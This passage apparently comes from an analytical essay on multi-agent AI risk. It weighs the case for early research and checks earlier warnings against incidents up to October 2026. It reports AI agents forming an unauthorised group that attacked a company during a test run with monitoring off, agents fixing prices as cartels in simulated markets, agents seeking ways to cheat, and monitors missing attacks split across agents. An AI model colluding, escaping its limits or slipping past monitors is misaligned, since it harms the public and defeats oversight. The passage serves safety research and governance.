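Suppose the total harm would be 100 units, and early work would prevent 60% of it while late work would prevent 30%. If acting early costs 17 units more, society gains 13 units from it (30 − 17). A company that pays for the work but suffers only part of the harm would gain from acting early only if it bore more than 57% of the harm (17/30). This is a numerical example of Critch's argument that nobody is responsible for this work.

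The rule does not cover Shah's main point, which is whether the same 20 units would achieve more elsewhere. If spending them on intent alignment brought a net gain of 25, that work should come first, even though work on groups of agents is also worth doing.

The rule also leaves out the option of studying the problem before deciding. Suppose a study costs 2 units and shows reliably whether the harm is coming. Early work is then needed only in the 10% of cases where the harm is coming, and the expected total cost is 2 + 0.1 × (20 + 400) = 44, compared with 60 for acting early in every case and 73 for waiting. No real study is that reliable, but even if it missed half of the true cases and never raised a false alarm, the total would be 59.5, about the same as acting early every time. This is the best argument for early research, and people can accept it without supporting early restrictions.

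A study helps only if someone acts on the result. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* describes frameworks that trigger particular safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears. For delegation, a marketplace could promise in advance to hold offers for an hour if tests showed agents fixing prices, but it would have to keep that promise even if it lost business.

### Which warnings came true

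As of October 2026, some of the earlier warnings can be checked. Anderson argues that the recent incidents were anticipated, and he is right about several of them.

| Warning | What had happened by October 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People will split a harmful job into harmless-looking parts for different agents (*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, 2025) | A hacking group did this with Claude, as Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 | Real use |
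| Agents will form unauthorised groups with dangerous abilities (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) | OpenAI's agents did this and attacked a real company | A test that escaped its limits |
| Agents will collude against the public interest (Hammond and colleagues) | Agents fixed prices in several simulated markets | Experiments |
| Agents will fail together (Hammond and colleagues) | Models share many errors, but no large failure among delegating agents is known | Experiments |
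| Harmful messages will spread from agent to agent (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) | They spread in experiments, and a short warning blocked most of them | Experiments |
| Trading between AI agents could destabilise markets (Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) | No known case | Theory and older software |
| Companies run by AI will slip out of human control (Critch, 2021) | Too early to judge | Theory |

The evidence on correlated failure has become more precise. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study of a triage system with three agents, in which joint errors were 3.53 times as frequent as they would be if the agents failed independently. The agents agreed in 57.2% of the errors. This supports the warning that agreement is poor proof of a right answer, but the study covered three agents in one design, not a whole industry.

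The absence of a disaster is only weak evidence against a warning if the conditions for that disaster have not yet arisen. Few AI agents hire strangers' agents on the open internet, so the lack of a crash among them is little evidence of what would happen if millions did. Experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues gave the warning about self-spreading messages a fairer test, and that risk now looks smaller than it did in 2024, at least for messages that openly ask to be passed on.

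The successes also deserve some caution, because the warnings were broad and most gave neither a date nor a probability. At least one of 17 general patterns will probably match something in almost any incident. Anderson also works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the report by Hammond and colleagues, so he is partly judging his own organisation's record. In a fairer test, researchers would state beforehand what they expect to happen, in which setting and by when, and what would count as a failed prediction.

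Critch's forecast about incentives has a mixed record. Companies still test models mostly one at a time, as he would have expected, but Anthropic has now published experiments on groups of agents, so the problem is no longer entirely neglected. Companies also have not solved the problem of aligning one system with one user. Many of the agents that found the message board in the Hugging Face incident were probably already looking for ways to cheat, which supports Krueger's doubts and Shah's decision to keep working on intent alignment.

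### Whether the early research helped

There appears to be no documented case in which early research on groups of agents prevented a real incident, partly because a prevented incident leaves little to report. Anderson names no such case. Published warnings were clearly not enough in the case of the Hugging Face attack. Researchers had described collusion between agents more than a year earlier, but OpenAI still ran the test with its monitoring switched off.

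Studying these risks in advance came closest to success when Anthropic changed the training of Opus 4.8 after earlier models had formed cartels in the simulated vending market. At that point, no one had yet reported such a cartel in a real market. The fix was incomplete, though, since the later Fable 5 still formed cartels.

Dafoe's idea of readiness also has some support. When OpenAI needed outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research already had people who could read the agents' records and publish an account within weeks. Building that expertise after the attack would have taken much longer. But both organisations had developed it largely by studying single models, so the case is better evidence for investing early in safety research generally than for studying delegation early.

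Early research has also begun to influence guidance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the stability of groups of agents as a distinct concern for governance, and cites the report by Hammond and colleagues. It also cites OWASP, an organisation that publishes widely used security advice, whose list of security risks covers faults that spread from one agent to another. The consensus adds that no single party can put the necessary safeguards in place, which is close to what Critch said in 2020. However, this official recognition does not yet give anyone the responsibility or funding to address the problem.

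A real incident has not guaranteed a response. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude to run an attack divided among agents. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitors miss such attacks when they watch each agent separately. In August 2026, he wrote that, to his knowledge, all current monitoring still worked that way.
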